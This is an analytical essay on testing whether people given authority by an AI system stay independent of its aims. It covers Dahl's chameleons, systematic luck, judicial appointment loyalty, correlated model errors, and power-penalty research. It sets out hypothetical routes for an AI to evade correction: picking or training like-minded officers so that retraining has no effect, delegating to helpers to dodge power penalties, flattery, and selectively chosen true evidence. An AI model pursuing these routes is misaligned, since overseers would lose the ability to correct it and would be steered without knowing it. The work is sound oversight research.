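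Dahl then imagined a senator who takes no position in advance, guesses which side will win and joins it. If this *chameleon* always guesses correctly, the Senate passes everything he votes for and rejects everything he votes against, so he ranks at the top. Common sense, Dahl wrote, tells us that the Senate has power over him and he has none over it. A *satellite* is a chameleon who copies one powerful colleague. If Senator Hoey had always followed Senator George, whom most observers considered the most powerful man in the Senate, the method would have ranked them equally. (Dahl had no evidence that Hoey did this.)

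In Dahl's terms, an AI system that predicts what Mara will sign and adopts it as an aim is a chameleon, while a Mara who signs whatever the AI wants is a satellite. The files would look much the same in both cases. Dahl's solution was to treat a chameleon as having no influence on the vote, but this requires observations from before the vote, which he thought would rarely exist. The foundation can also run a test that Dahl could not. It can reset the AI's aims and see whether Mara's choices change, whereas nobody could reset Senator George's opinions to see whether Hoey's changed too.

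Dahl's formal definition is open to the same error. He measured power as the difference between the probability of a response when the powerful person acts and when they don't, and he equated the absence of power with statistical independence. He deliberately avoided the question of whether power is a kind of causation. In his main example, a professor threatens to fail a student who doesn't read a book over the holidays, and the chance of the student reading it rises from 1% to 99%. The calculation works because Dahl assumed that nothing else relevant had changed, which isn't true in the case of the flood report. If we replaced the professor's threat with the AI system's preferences and used the figures from the files, we would credit the system with a power of 0.83 − 0.27 = 0.56 over someone who ignores it.

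### Power, luck and farmers

When the AI system agrees with an independent Mara, it gets what it wants without trying, which Barry called luck. Such luck can last. *Power and luck*, by Steven Lukes and LaDawn Haglund, gives the example of two countries, one with interests closer to those of the United States. Events will go that country's way more often, which makes it luckier than the other but not more powerful.

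The political scientist Keith Dowding used the term *systematic luck* for cases where people regularly get what they want because of their place in society, without having to act. He told Zan Boag in an interview that the idea came partly from the case of British farmers after the Second World War. These farmers made up about 2% of voters and weren't concentrated in marginal constituencies, yet both Conservative and Labour governments often did what they wanted. One explanation was that farming was strategically important, so the government wanted much the same things as the farmers.

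Dowding separates power from luck by varying what other people want. He defines an actor's power as the probability that they get what they want, if they act, across all the situations that differ from the real one only in everyone else's preferences. Farmers who were merely lucky would have lost if governments had stopped caring about food supplies. In the grant example, Dowding's approach would keep the AI system's aim fixed on barriers and change Mara's mind. If she then signs for the library and the system can't stop her, the system was only lucky. The independence test instead varies what the AI system wants, so the two procedures check different things, and an evaluator could use both.

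Barry's definitions and the independence test give different results for the obliging Mara. The AI system would gain nothing by trying to get its way with her, so by Barry's definitions it is perfectly lucky and has no decisiveness. Yet she fails the independence test. Luck therefore covers both the case where Mara wants the same thing as the AI system for her own reasons and the case where she signs for it because the system wants it.

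Lukes and Haglund make a related objection to Dowding, who had suggested that capitalists are systematically lucky because elected governments protect their interests without being asked. They argue that capitalists constrain politicians just by carrying on their ordinary business, since elections depend on how the economy is doing. They also doubt that chance could explain a lasting match between someone's interests and what happens, and expect power to be part of the explanation. Dowding told Boag that he never used "luck" to mean mere chance. He agreed that privilege reproduces itself, but thought it important to know whether anyone is acting to reproduce it, because the remedy depends on the answer.

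His point about remedies applies to the foundation. If Mara agrees with the AI system because of a flood report, restricting the system won't change her grants, but if she agrees because she is reading the register, hiding the register might change them. Lukes and Haglund's suspicion is also useful, because a match that lasts for years should be explained. The reason could even be how the foundation came to choose her for the job.

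### Deferring to a guess

In the 1930s the political scientist Carl Friedrich described how one party can influence another without doing anything, and called this the rule of *anticipated reactions*. His example was the British Foreign Office, where officials discussed almost every day how the public and Parliament might react to their plans. They rarely had to reverse a policy because they had already adjusted it. Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official there, could remember only one occasion on which public opinion had forced the Foreign Office to change its policy, and he mistook this for a sign that the public had little influence.

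In *Some questions about the concept of power*, Nagel (1968) argued that Dahl's conditions exclude this kind of influence because they require a positive action by the powerful party and a demonstrable connection between the two parties. Dahl's conditions would therefore miss the obliging Mara, whose dependence on the AI system involves no action by the system.

A person who defers to an AI system relies on a belief about what it wants, and that belief may be wrong. *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power* (Samuel and Zelditch, 1986) lists four sources of people's expectations about a powerful party: their own dealings with it, what a third party tells them, experience of similar parties, and traditions about parties of that kind. Only some of these sources reflect changes in the AI's aims, so the independence test treats them differently.

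Suppose an officer asks a colleague in the technical team which project the system favours, and signs for the one the colleague names. The colleague is right 80% of the time, whichever project the system favours. If the staff set the system's preference to the library, the officer signs for the library with probability 0.8. If they set it to barriers, she signs for the library with probability 0.2. Her dependence score is therefore 0.6. A second officer is just as eager to please, but assumes that all AI systems favour engineering projects. She signs for barriers every time, so her score is 0.

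The AI's preferences have no effect on the second officer's choices. She would go on signing for barriers if the system preferred a library, or if the staff switched it off without telling her. But her responsiveness to her own values is also 0, so she isn't deciding for herself.

Beliefs can also be out of date. If an officer formed her view of the AI system last year and revises it only in December, a change in its aims won't affect anything she signs before then. A trial that ran from April to June would give her a score of 0, while one that ran for two years might give her a score close to 1. Samuel and Zelditch began with the intuition that as power settles into a stable pattern, people comply more and the powerful party makes fewer open demands. If they were right, outdated beliefs matter more, because the officers most used to deferring would show the fewest signs of it and might be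 the slowest to notice that the system's aims had changed.

### A second adviser with similar training

Suppose Mara stops looking at the register and instead asks a different AI system for advice, which she always takes. Another company built this system with similar data and methods, and it usually recommends the project that the foundation's system favours. The technical staff test her by changing the aims of the foundation's system. The change doesn't affect the adviser, which still recommends barriers, so Mara still signs for them and her score is 0.

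The result is correct but incomplete. The foundation's own system has no influence over her and is only lucky, but her choices still depend on something the two systems share. Suppose their shared training makes each system favour barriers with probability 0.9, and a different style of training would have made that probability 0.1.

| What changes | Mara's chance of choosing barriers | Dependence score |
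|---|---|---|
| The aims of the foundation's system | 0.9 under either setting | 0 |
| The adviser's aims | 1 or 0 | 1 |
| The training that both systems share | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.8 |

If the designers are worried about one particular system keeping control of the budget, the test has worked and Mara has passed. But if they are worried that grants will come to reflect whatever aims this style of training tends to produce, they have tested the wrong variable.

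There is good evidence that separately built models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two related models from Meta did so 97% of the time on one set of questions. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, although neither company has publicly described any connection between them. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

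*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found confident errors that GPT and Claude models shared, but it had only 46 questions and the overlap wasn't statistically significant.

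Choosing an adviser from a different family of models helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims, using 15 models from five families. In their main comparison they read each model's judgement from its internal activity with a simple classifier. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 if they came from the same family and 0.26 if they didn't. The chance that both accept a false claim depends on this correlation, $\rho$, and on how often each accepts false claims, $p_1$ and $p_2$:

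$$P(\text{both accept it}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two advisers each accept one false claim in ten. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.26 this rises to 3.3%, and with 0.36 to 4.2%. So when the first adviser tells Mara something false, the second confirms it about 33% of the time if the two come from different families and 42% if they come from the same one, compared with 10% if they are independent. In the actual data, mixing families helped even less. Pairs from different families accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family, and the order reversed with a different type of classifier. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than which family they came from.

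Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An auditor could ask both advisers whether the barriers would cost more than the library and, separately, whether the barriers would cost less. If both advisers say yes to both questions, they share an error, whatever the true costs are. The method can't detect when both advisers accept the false statement and reject the true one, because that looks the same as agreement on the truth.

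All of this evidence concerns errors, and two systems can misread the same flood map without having the same aims. There is less evidence about shared aims. The 20 models that Wang and colleagues studied shared a tendency to cut tedious jobs short, which suggests that similar training can produce similar preferences. But the models that Menon and colleagues put in charge of a simulated fund reacted quite differently when their instructions changed. It is therefore not safe to assume either that a second adviser shares the first one's aims or that it doesn't.

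An evaluator can deal with part of the problem by listing every AI system that Mara consults and changing their aims separately and together. Changing their shared training would be more informative, but hardly anyone outside the companies that built them could do it.

### False alarms and misses

The table compares three methods: looking for a correlation in the files, setting the aims of the foundation's AI system and comparing averages, and asking what the same officer would have done if those aims alone had been different. A false alarm is a finding of dependence on the AI system where there is none. In the office with half followers and half contrarians, the two groups cancel out in the average.

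| Case | Correlation in the files | Setting the AI's aims | Same officer, different AI aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood report moves both Mara and the AI | False alarm | Correctly finds no dependence | Correctly finds no dependence |
| Ruth leans towards the AI, but the flood report hides it | Miss | Correctly finds dependence | Correctly finds dependence |
| The AI learns its aims from Mara | False alarm | Correctly finds no dependence | Correct, but a false alarm if we reason back to a Mara with different wishes |
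| The obliging Mara reads the register | Correct, if the AI's aims have varied | Correctly finds dependence | Correctly finds dependence |
| An officer always guesses that the AI wants barriers | Finds no dependence, and misses her deference | Finds no dependence, and misses her deference | Finds no dependence, and misses her deference |
| Half the officers are followers and half are contrarians | Miss | Miss | Correctly finds dependence |
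| Mara follows a second adviser with similar training | False alarm about the foundation's system | Misses the influence of the shared training | Misses the influence of the shared training |

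## People chosen or shaped before the handover

Mara may hold the signing authority because the AI system picked her. Suppose the foundation has ten programme officers. Five would sign for barriers, for their own reasons, and five would sign for the library. The AI system can tell from their past grants which each would choose. In March it wants barriers, so it hands its authority to Mara, who spent the winter studying the flood maps. If it had wanted the library, it would have picked Noor, who runs a reading group.

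After the handover, the system leaves Mara alone. If the technical staff retrained it to favour the library, she would still sign for barriers, so her dependence score is 0. Her choice also follows her own values. She passes both tests, yet the system still gets the outcome it wanted back in March. This is the main gap in a test that covers only the AI's later preferences.

The system may even have a reason to prefer someone who passes. If it wants to protect its present aim from its designers, it does better with an independent person than with an obedient one, whose choice would change if the system were retrained. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the staff will retrain it to favour the library before April. The obliging Mara would then sign for the library. The board refuses one grant in ten, so if the system gives her the authority, the chance of barriers as seen from March is 0.7 ×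 0.9 = 0.63. With the studious Mara the chance is 0.9, because retraining the system doesn't affect her choice.

### Helpers that take no orders

Stuart Armstrong reached a related result in 2020 about penalties on an AI's own power when the AI can act through a helper. A helper that obeys the AI still counts as part of the AI's power, like the Mara who obeyed its messages. If the helper takes no orders, its abilities aren't counted. An AI therefore has to give up some control over a helper to avoid a penalty on gains in power. Armstrong concluded that helpers would mostly neutralise attainable utility preservation, even when it also penalises losses.

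His helpers were simulated robots, but the reasoning also applies to an officer who ignores the AI's messages. A person outside the AI's control would pass the independence test, but a penalty on the AI's own power would leave out that person's abilities. So people can pass the test even when the AI is escaping the penalty in the way the test was meant to detect.

We could try adding the helper's abilities to the AI's. Armstrong thought this would be difficult because someone would first have to define a helper. A boulder rolling in a convenient direction might do a helper's job, but it makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn, as we can with Mara. However, a commenter on his analysis pointed out that penalizing everyone's abilities would give the AI a reason to stop people from becoming good at achieving things, which defeats the purpose of a handover.

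Turner proposed a different repair. He argued that an AI could become much better at pursuing its own objective while its measured ability to pursue the auxiliary goals stayed the same. He therefore replaced the auxiliary goals with the AI's own objective, $R$, and penalised only gains:

$$\text{gain}(a) = \max\big(\mathbb{E}[V_R \mid a] - \mathbb{E}[V_R \mid \varnothing],\; 0\big)$$

Here $V_R$ is the best total score the AI could expect on its own objective from then on, either after action $a$ or after doing nothing for one step. Turner divided the gain by what the AI would lose by doing nothing for that step, so that the penalty wouldn't fade when the differences were small. In a small simulated world, one version of the original penalty let the AI disable its off switch at any strictness setting up to 1, while the repaired penalty allowed this only at settings up to 0.125.

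The choice of Mara shows a limit of the repair. The AI system can get barriers with probability 0.9 by signing for them itself, or with probability 0.9 by handing over to her, so it gains nothing by the handover. (Turner's division can magnify a slight gain, such as getting barriers a day sooner, so a strict setting might still deter the system.)

Armstrong argued more generally that the penalty is always zero when the AI does nothing, because it compares each action with doing nothing. Once a helper is at work, the AI can stay idle without further penalty, and creating the helper may not register as a gain either. He thought the underlying problem was that an AI can change what it counts as able to do by restricting its own future actions. Turner largely agreed. He had fixed several other faults in the penalty but not this one, which he took as weak evidence that it was harder to fix.

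### One number for two sets of aims

An AI that can't find a like-minded officer might train someone to become one. Suppose the system ran the foundation's staff training over the winter and filled the course with material about floods because it wanted flood barriers. By March, Mara cares about little besides floods. Harms's term for preserving people's existing values would penalize this training, but it wouldn't penalize picking someone whose values already suited the system.

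Harms described an odder case, in which an AI draws a random number and uses it to set both its own goal and a person's values. For example, an even number might make the AI aim for barriers and Mara care about floods, while an odd number would make the AI aim for the library and Mara care about reading. If the AI still makes the grants itself, anyone who learns that Mara wants a library can infer that the number was odd, that the AI is also aiming for a library, and that she will get one. The same inference works for barriers, so her values appear to decide the grant. But if she changed her mind for a reason unrelated to the number, the grant would stay the same. Harms therefore held the number fixed when he varied a person's values.

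Suppose the AI draws the number, shapes Mara to match and then gives her the authority. She always signs for what the AI wants. But if the staff reset the AI's aim after the handover, her choice doesn't change, so she passes the independence test. The number is a shared cause, like the flood report that reached both Mara and the AI, except that here the AI used it to shape her.

### Judges and the presidents who chose them

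US presidents openly choose Supreme Court justices who share their views. Once the Senate has confirmed a justice, the president can't give her orders or dismiss her. Charles Pinckney, an early American politician, doubted that this made judges independent, because they could never forget who had appointed them.

Epstein and Posner (2016), in *Supreme Court Justices’ Loyalty to the President*, looked for this kind of loyalty in the Court's votes from 1937 to 2014. They took cases in which the president's administration had a stake, usually because the federal government was a party. They then compared how often justices voted for the government under the president who had appointed them and under later presidents. Since a justice might simply prefer her own party, they also made a stricter comparison that included only later presidents of the same party:

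| Votes for the government | Under the appointing president | Under other presidents of the same party |
|---|---|---|
| All justices | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Justices whom Democrats appointed | 67.4% | 59.1% |
| Justices whom Republicans appointed | 64.4% | 63.1% |

The difference for Republican appointees was not statistically significant. Epstein and Posner then adjusted for other influences, including ideology, the president's popularity and whether the government had brought the appeal. After these adjustments, Democratic appointees supported their own president 66% of the time and other Democratic presidents 60% of the time.

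Shared views seem to matter more than loyalty. In the wider comparison with all later presidents, justices supported the president who appointed them about five percentage points more often. The difference between justices whose ideology was very far from the president's and those whose ideology was very close was about 19 points, with support rising from 49% to 68%. This suggests that a president gains more by choosing a justice with similar views than by counting on gratitude.

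The evidence for loyalty has several weaknesses. The appointing president always comes first in a justice's career, so the comparison cannot fully separate loyalty from the passage of time. Epstein and Posner found no trend over the first three years for the 11 justices they could check, but that is weak evidence about changes over decades. In the stricter comparison, Franklin Roosevelt's appointees cast about half of the votes that justices cast under their appointing presidents, and 82% of the votes that Democratic appointees cast under theirs. Justices who had been the president's friends or employees were no more loyal than the others, although there were few to compare. Two of the earlier studies that Epstein and Posner review found no sign that justices favoured the president who appointed them.

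The 2016 study left Elena Kagan and Sonia Sotomayor out of its comparisons because they had served only under Barack Obama, who appointed them. Feldman's *How deferential is the Roberts court to presidential power?* includes votes up to the summer of 2025. Both justices supported the government more often under Republican administrations than under Democratic ones, and Kagan's gap was among the largest on the Court. This doesn't look like loyalty to Obama, but Feldman didn't adjust for the kinds of cases involved or separate Obama's administration from Joe Biden's.

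A more useful way to study selection is to compare judges chosen by different presidents while the same president is in office. ABA Journal's *Trump’s appellate judge appointees have voted overwhelmingly in his favor* describes a New York Times count of rulings on Donald Trump's agenda in 2025. Trump's appointees to the appeals courts voted for his policies 133 times and against them 12 times, a higher rate of support than among other Republican presidents' appointees. Selection could explain this, but so could gratitude or hopes of promotion to the Supreme Court.

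Choosing different judges can also change votes without changing outcomes. *Does Party Affiliation Trump Appointing President?* (2026) found that Trump's appointees to the appeals courts were more likely than other Republican appointees to cast conservative votes. But three-judge panels that included them did not produce more conservative outcomes.

Presidents seem to have become better at choosing justices. *Making the Supreme Court*, a history of appointments from 1930 to 2020, concludes that testing candidates on specific policies appears to have produced more reliable justices. But justices can still disappoint the presidents who picked them, as when Trump complained in September 2026 that some of his had not ruled as he expected (de Guzman, 2026, *Trump Criticizes His Supreme Court Picks Over Mail-In Ballot Ruling*).

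Tenure stops a president from controlling a justice, but it also stops the next president from undoing the appointment. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1989 that politicians insulate officials from political control to protect their own policies from reversal after they leave power. Mara's independence likewise protects the AI system's March aim from retraining in May.

### Moving the test back to March

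To close the gap, we can vary the AI's preferences when it chooses or shapes the person, as well as after the handover. Let $A_0$ be its preference at the earlier time and $A_1$ its preference after the handover. For each combination, an evaluator works out who would have received the power and what that person would have done with it. The extended test requires the later use to be the same in every case:

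$$H_{a_0,a_1}(u) = H_{a_0',a_1'}(u) \quad \text{for all } a_0, a_0', a_1, a_1' \text{ and every } u \text{ that can arise}$$

$H$ now stands for what the holder of the authority does, whoever that is, so a change of person doesn't always change $H$. If the AI would have picked Noor, but the flood maps would have persuaded her to sign for barriers too, the AI's choice of person made no difference to the grant.

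The table gives dependence scores for several ways of choosing an officer. The AI system actually wants barriers throughout, and each column shows what happens if someone makes it want the library at the stated time.

| How the officer gets the authority | After the handover only | At the choice only | At both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI picks the studious Mara for her views | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The board draws one of the ten officers by lot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
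| The AI picks from two officers whom the board draws by lot | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| The board draws the obliging Mara by lot | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The AI picks the studious Mara, but would have picked the obliging one if it had wanted the library | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the third row, the AI chooses an officer from a shortlist drawn at random. If five of the ten officers favour each project, both officers on a shortlist of two favour the library with probability 2/9. An AI that wants barriers therefore gets an officer who favours them with probability 7/9, while an AI that wants the library gets one with probability 2/9. The score is the difference, 5/9 or about 0.56. With a shortlist of three, it rises to 0.83.

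The last row shows why the evaluator has to change both preferences together. Suppose no officer favours the library herself, so an AI that wants one needs an officer who follows the register. If the AI wants the library only in March, it picks the obliging Mara, but by April the register again shows a preference for barriers and she signs for them. If it wants the library only after the handover, the studious Mara already has the authority and ignores the change. The grant changes only if the AI wants the library at both times. The simplest version of the extended test is therefore to give the AI that aim in March and leave it in place.

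With Harms's random number, if the staff change the AI's aim in March but leave the number alone, Mara still acquires the values that the number gives her, and the score is 0. The evaluator therefore has to vary the number. This challenges the premise that an agent's power lies in the difference its preferences make, because here the AI's preference makes no difference and the AI still gets what it wants every time. An AI that shaped people because of what it wanted would be easier to detect.

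Choosing a person is also easier to repeat than granting them power. The staff could reset the system's aim a hundred times and record which officer it names each time, without giving anyone the authority. Shaping a person is harder to test this way. If the training course began in October, the staff would have to reset the aim before October and run the whole course again.

### Everyone's values came from somewhere

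One could object that the extended test would disqualify everybody. Mara's parents, teachers and colleagues helped to form her values. If outside influence on a person's values meant that their power belonged to someone else, nobody would hold any power.

The test requires only that the person would have used the power in the same way if this particular AI system had wanted something else. Her childhood doesn't affect the result if the system played no part in it. If the system taught her a course, she still passes as long as it would have given the same course whatever it wanted, no matter how much the course changed her.

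But the objection would become more serious if one AI system had taught most of the foundation's staff since they were at school. Almost every officer's values might then have been different if the system had had different aims, so almost nobody would pass the test. I think the test would still measure how far the system had shaped the people available, but it couldn't help the board choose between them.

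Another objection is that there is no neutral baseline to compare Mara with. Without the AI's influence, the authority might have gone to the director's favourite, the longest-serving officer or the winner of a lottery, and each comparison gives a different answer.

The extended test compares one AI preference with another, so we don't have to decide whether Mara or Noor is the neutral choice. If a system that wanted barriers would pick Mara and one that wanted the library would pick Noor, the grant depends on what the system wants.

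Like the original test, this one misses any influence that stays the same whatever the AI wants. Suppose the system always picks the officer who asks the fewest questions, because such officers give it better ratings. It would pick her whether it wanted barriers or a library, so the score is 0, although the foundation now has a careless signatory. To detect this, the evaluator needs an outside comparison, and a lottery among the officers would be a reasonable one. Turner similarly thought that his penalty could use a random action as the baseline instead of doing nothing, as long as that action didn't systematically help the AI to gain power. But the board would have to adopt the lottery as a convention, and a different convention could give a different result.

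### Holding the power and having had one's way

When the AI system picks the studious Mara for her views, the extended test fails. Yet she still seems to hold the power, because she can sign for either project, she decides on the evidence, and the system can't stop her. If surveyors found a mistake in the flood maps and she switched to the library, the system would have predicted her choice wrongly, as presidents sometimes do with the justices they appoint.

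Whether Mara now holds the power and whether the AI has already got what it wanted are separate questions, and for the studious Mara the answer to both can be yes. The first depends on her own values and on the AI's later preferences. The second depends on what would have happened if the AI had wanted something else when it chose or shaped her.

The two problems also need different remedies. Hiding the register or correcting the AI's aims doesn't help if the AI chose Mara for views she still holds. The board would have to overrule her grants or take back her authority, and taking it back may be unfair, since she has done nothing wrong. It is easier to act before the handover, by not letting the AI choose the person, or at least by limiting it to a shortlist that somebody else has drawn up.

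The length of the appointment matters too. If Mara's authority ends in December and the board chooses her successor, the system's choice in March directly affects nine months of grants. A judge whom a president appoints at fifty, by contrast, may sit for thirty years.

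## Advice, evidence and persuasion

Suppose the AI system notices in April that the river is rising faster than the old flood maps predicted. It comes to want barriers for that reason, and it tells Mara about the river. She had planned to sign for the library, but she changes her mind. It would be strange to count this against her independence, since an independent person would also take news of a flood into account.

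The independence test already allows for this case. If a system that wanted the library would also have told Mara about the river, she would sign for barriers either way, and her dependence score would be 0.

The difficulty arises when the system's aims affect what it finds out or passes on. Suppose it has time for one survey before each grant. If it wants barriers, it surveys the river and finds a flood risk. If it wants the library, it surveys the schools and finds that hundreds of children have nowhere to read. It reports the results honestly, and Mara checks the figures and signs for the project they support. Her score is 1, even though she has responded only to good evidence.

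### Should good evidence count against her?

On the *strict* view, any dependence on the AI's later preferences counts against the handover, but on the *permissive* view, it depends on how the preferences affect the choice. Influence through evidence that Mara can check does not count.

The permissive view is based on how we treat other people. If a colleague who wanted the library had surveyed the schools, nobody would say that Mara's authority had passed to the colleague. The survey sways her because of what she cares about, and would not if she cared only about floods. Manipulation, as Turner describes it, works whatever the person's preferences. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly distinguishes influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens someone's ability to reason from persuasion that appeals to reasons and evidence. The strict view also seems to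 reward ignorance, because an officer who never reads anything scores 0.

Defenders of the strict view can reply that the designers penalised the AI's power because they didn't want events to follow its aims, and events can follow its aims through good arguments too. Most grants have some merit, so an AI that knows far more than Mara can find true and relevant support for nearly any of them. Evidence may be its most effective tool. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points out of 100 when it gave facts and counterarguments, and by about 4 when it had to persuade without them. The comparison with a colleague also assumes that other colleagues will argue the other side. In court, each lawyer picks the evidence that helps their own client, which is tolerable because the opposing lawyer does the same, but Mara has only one adviser.

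### Holding the evidence fixed

To apply the permissive view, an evaluator has to separate the routes by which the AI's preferences affect Mara. A *path-specific effect* is the part of one variable's effect on another that travels along chosen routes. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first published in 2001) uses a US court ruling on job discrimination as a model. The court asked whether the employer would have acted in the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex and everything else had been the same. An applicant's sex might also affect the decision through their qualifications, but the case was not about that route.

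For Mara, we change the AI's preference and keep the evidence as it was. Let $E_a$ be the evidence that reaches her when the AI prefers $a$. Then $H_{a',E_a}$ is what she would choose if the AI came to prefer $a'$ but she still received the evidence that goes with $a$. Her dependence through all the other routes is:

$$\delta_{\text{other}}(a \to a') = \frac{1}{2}\sum_h \big| P(H_{a',E_a}=h) - P(H_a=h) \big|$$

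The other routes include flattery, threats and any reliance on the AI that has built up over time. Suppose the AI sends each survey with a covering message that praises Mara's judgement whenever she leans towards the project the AI wants. The table gives her chance of signing for the library.

| | Message from a system that wants barriers | Message from a system that wants the library |
|---|---|---|
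| River survey | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| School survey | 0.6 | 0.9 |

A system that wants barriers sends the river survey with the first message, and one that wants the library sends the school survey with the second. Her total dependence score is therefore 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, which is the figure that matters on the strict view. If we start from a system that wants barriers and hold the river survey fixed, changing only the message changes her chance by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Changing only the survey changes it by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

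These two parts add up to 0.6, not 0.7, because the praise works better alongside a survey that supports it. The message's share also depends on the starting point. If we start from a system that wants the library and hold the school survey fixed, the message accounts for 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Pearl describes an extreme case, in which a drug works only with aspirin and the patient takes aspirin only when on the drug. If we hold aspirin at zero, its level without the drug, the drug seems to do nothing. To avoid missing flattery in the same way, an evaluator should try every starting point and report the largest figure.

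The staff could measure all four numbers in the table, because the survey and the message are separate documents. For example, a system that wants the library could write the message that goes with the river survey. Robins and Richardson (2020) generalise this idea in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*. They divide a treatment into components that an experimenter could give separately, so that researchers can use randomised trials to study the routes by which the treatment has its effect.

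This becomes impossible when the routes share a step. Suppose friendly messages make Mara trust the system more, and that trust makes her check the surveys less carefully and also sign in order to please. To isolate the effect of her wish to please, we would need her trust to be high for one purpose and low for the other at the same moment. Statisticians call a variable like trust in this example a *recanting witness*. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) cites a proof by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that, in most settings, nobody can identify the average effect of each route when such a variable exists.

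### Training an AI to ignore a route

Designers could also use the split to change what the AI tries to do. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, introduced this approach for parts of the world they call *delicate*. These are parts for which it is hard to write down a good reward and easy for deliberate influence to do harm, such as a person's political beliefs. The AI's score for an action $a$ leaves out whatever the action achieves through the delicate part $Z$:

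$$\text{score}(a) = U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

Here $U$ is the ordinary reward, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is how the delicate part would have turned out under a default action $\bar a$.

In their simplest example, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the robot can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. An agent with the path-specific objective treats the person's position as delicate and evaluates the short way as if they would still be standing there after a push, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way.

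Suppose the designers treat Mara's opinion as delicate and make sending her nothing the default. The AI system would then gain nothing by flattering her, but nor would it gain anything by telling her about the river. Carey and Everitt similarly object that a related method gives an AI no reason to keep the human properly informed. If the designers instead treated only her mood and her trust as delicate, the system would have a reason to inform her, but also a reason to choose the information that suits its aims.

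Removing an AI's incentive to influence people doesn't stop it from influencing them. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommender system whose users became more interested in whatever articles it showed them. Path-specific training, which removes the incentive to change users' preferences, slowed the drift in those preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is therefore safe only if unintended influence on the delicate part of the environment, such as users' preferences, is unlikely to do harm, which they say is hard to prove.

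Later work has developed the link between incentives and causal paths. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision, through that outcome, to something it values. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method that removes an agent's incentive to control later states of the world but leaves its incentive to influence the approval it gets for its current step. An adviser trained this way on Mara's approval would have no reason to cultivate her reliance over many rounds, as Oberman's adviser does, but it could still flatter her in today's message.

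### True statements chosen for a purpose

Leaving out facts ought to count as an improper route, but holding the evidence fixed also holds the omissions fixed. Suppose the AI system knows three facts that favour barriers and three that favour the library, and shows Mara only the three that support the project it wants. She confirms that they are true and signs accordingly. Her total dependence score is 1, but her score with the evidence held fixed is 0, because the system's preferences affect her only through true statements that she can check.

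We could repair the permissive test by holding fixed the information the system has instead of what it shows Mara. Its choice of three facts out of six would then count against it. But the river and school surveys would still pass, because each system has only the information it chose to look for. To catch those as well, we would have to hold fixed only the state of the world before the system began looking. The permissive test would then cover every way the system's preferences could influence Mara, which would make it the same as the strict test.

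I think this favours the strict view for any adviser that can choose its own evidence. The strict view still lets Mara learn whatever the system would have reported regardless of its aims, and the foundation can arrange to get more advice of that kind. For example, the board could decide which surveys to run and require the system to report all the results. The drawback is that the system may be better than the board at identifying what is worth investigating.

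A rule that the AI must mention every relevant fact wouldn't be enough. For each of 160 decisions, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave 12 model configurations the same six true facts, three in favour and three against, and asked for a short summary. In one version the instructions were neutral, and in the other the model worked for an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to take up a financial product.

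| | Neutral instructions | With an institutional goal |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable facts included | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Unfavourable facts included | 99.6% | 98.5% |

The models left out almost nothing in either version, but the order and wording changed. With a goal, the share of pairs in which a favourable fact came before an unfavourable one rose by about 11 percentage points. The wording also moved towards the goal in all 12 configurations, for example by describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just" that amount. The effect was strongest in media, workplace and financial decisions and close to zero in legal ones for most models. These are measurements of the summaries, so we can't tell from them how many readers would have decided differently. The goals also came from instructions, and the models included GPT-5.4 and several small open ones, so current systems might behave differently.

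There is evidence that true statements can move people towards false conclusions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that GPT-4o raised belief in a conspiracy theory by about 12 points when told to argue for it, and by 4.6 points when also told to use only accurate claims. Part of this drop came from conversations in which the model refused to argue for the theory. When it did argue for it, the effect was 64% as large as without the accuracy instruction.

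### Defining improper influence

An evaluator might avoid sorting routes by hand if there were a general definition of improper influence. Carey and Everitt come close to needing one, because corrigibility is usually taken to require that an AI does not manipulate the people who correct it. They replace that requirement with *vigilance*. A person is vigilant if they ask the AI to shut down whenever, given what they know, letting it continue is worse than stopping it:

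$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{information}] < \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{off}} \mid \text{information}] \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the person requests shutdown}$$

$U$ is how well things go by the person's own values. The condition rules out threats and lies that keep a harmful system running. But if the AI system's work is worth 5 to Mara and its steering of her grants costs her 3, keeping it on is worth 2 and shutting it down is worth 0, so a vigilant Mara leaves it on and the steering continues. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this gap, giving the example of an AI that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. They also point out that a designer would need to know the person's values to apply the condition directly, and a designer who knew them would have much less need for the person's instructions.

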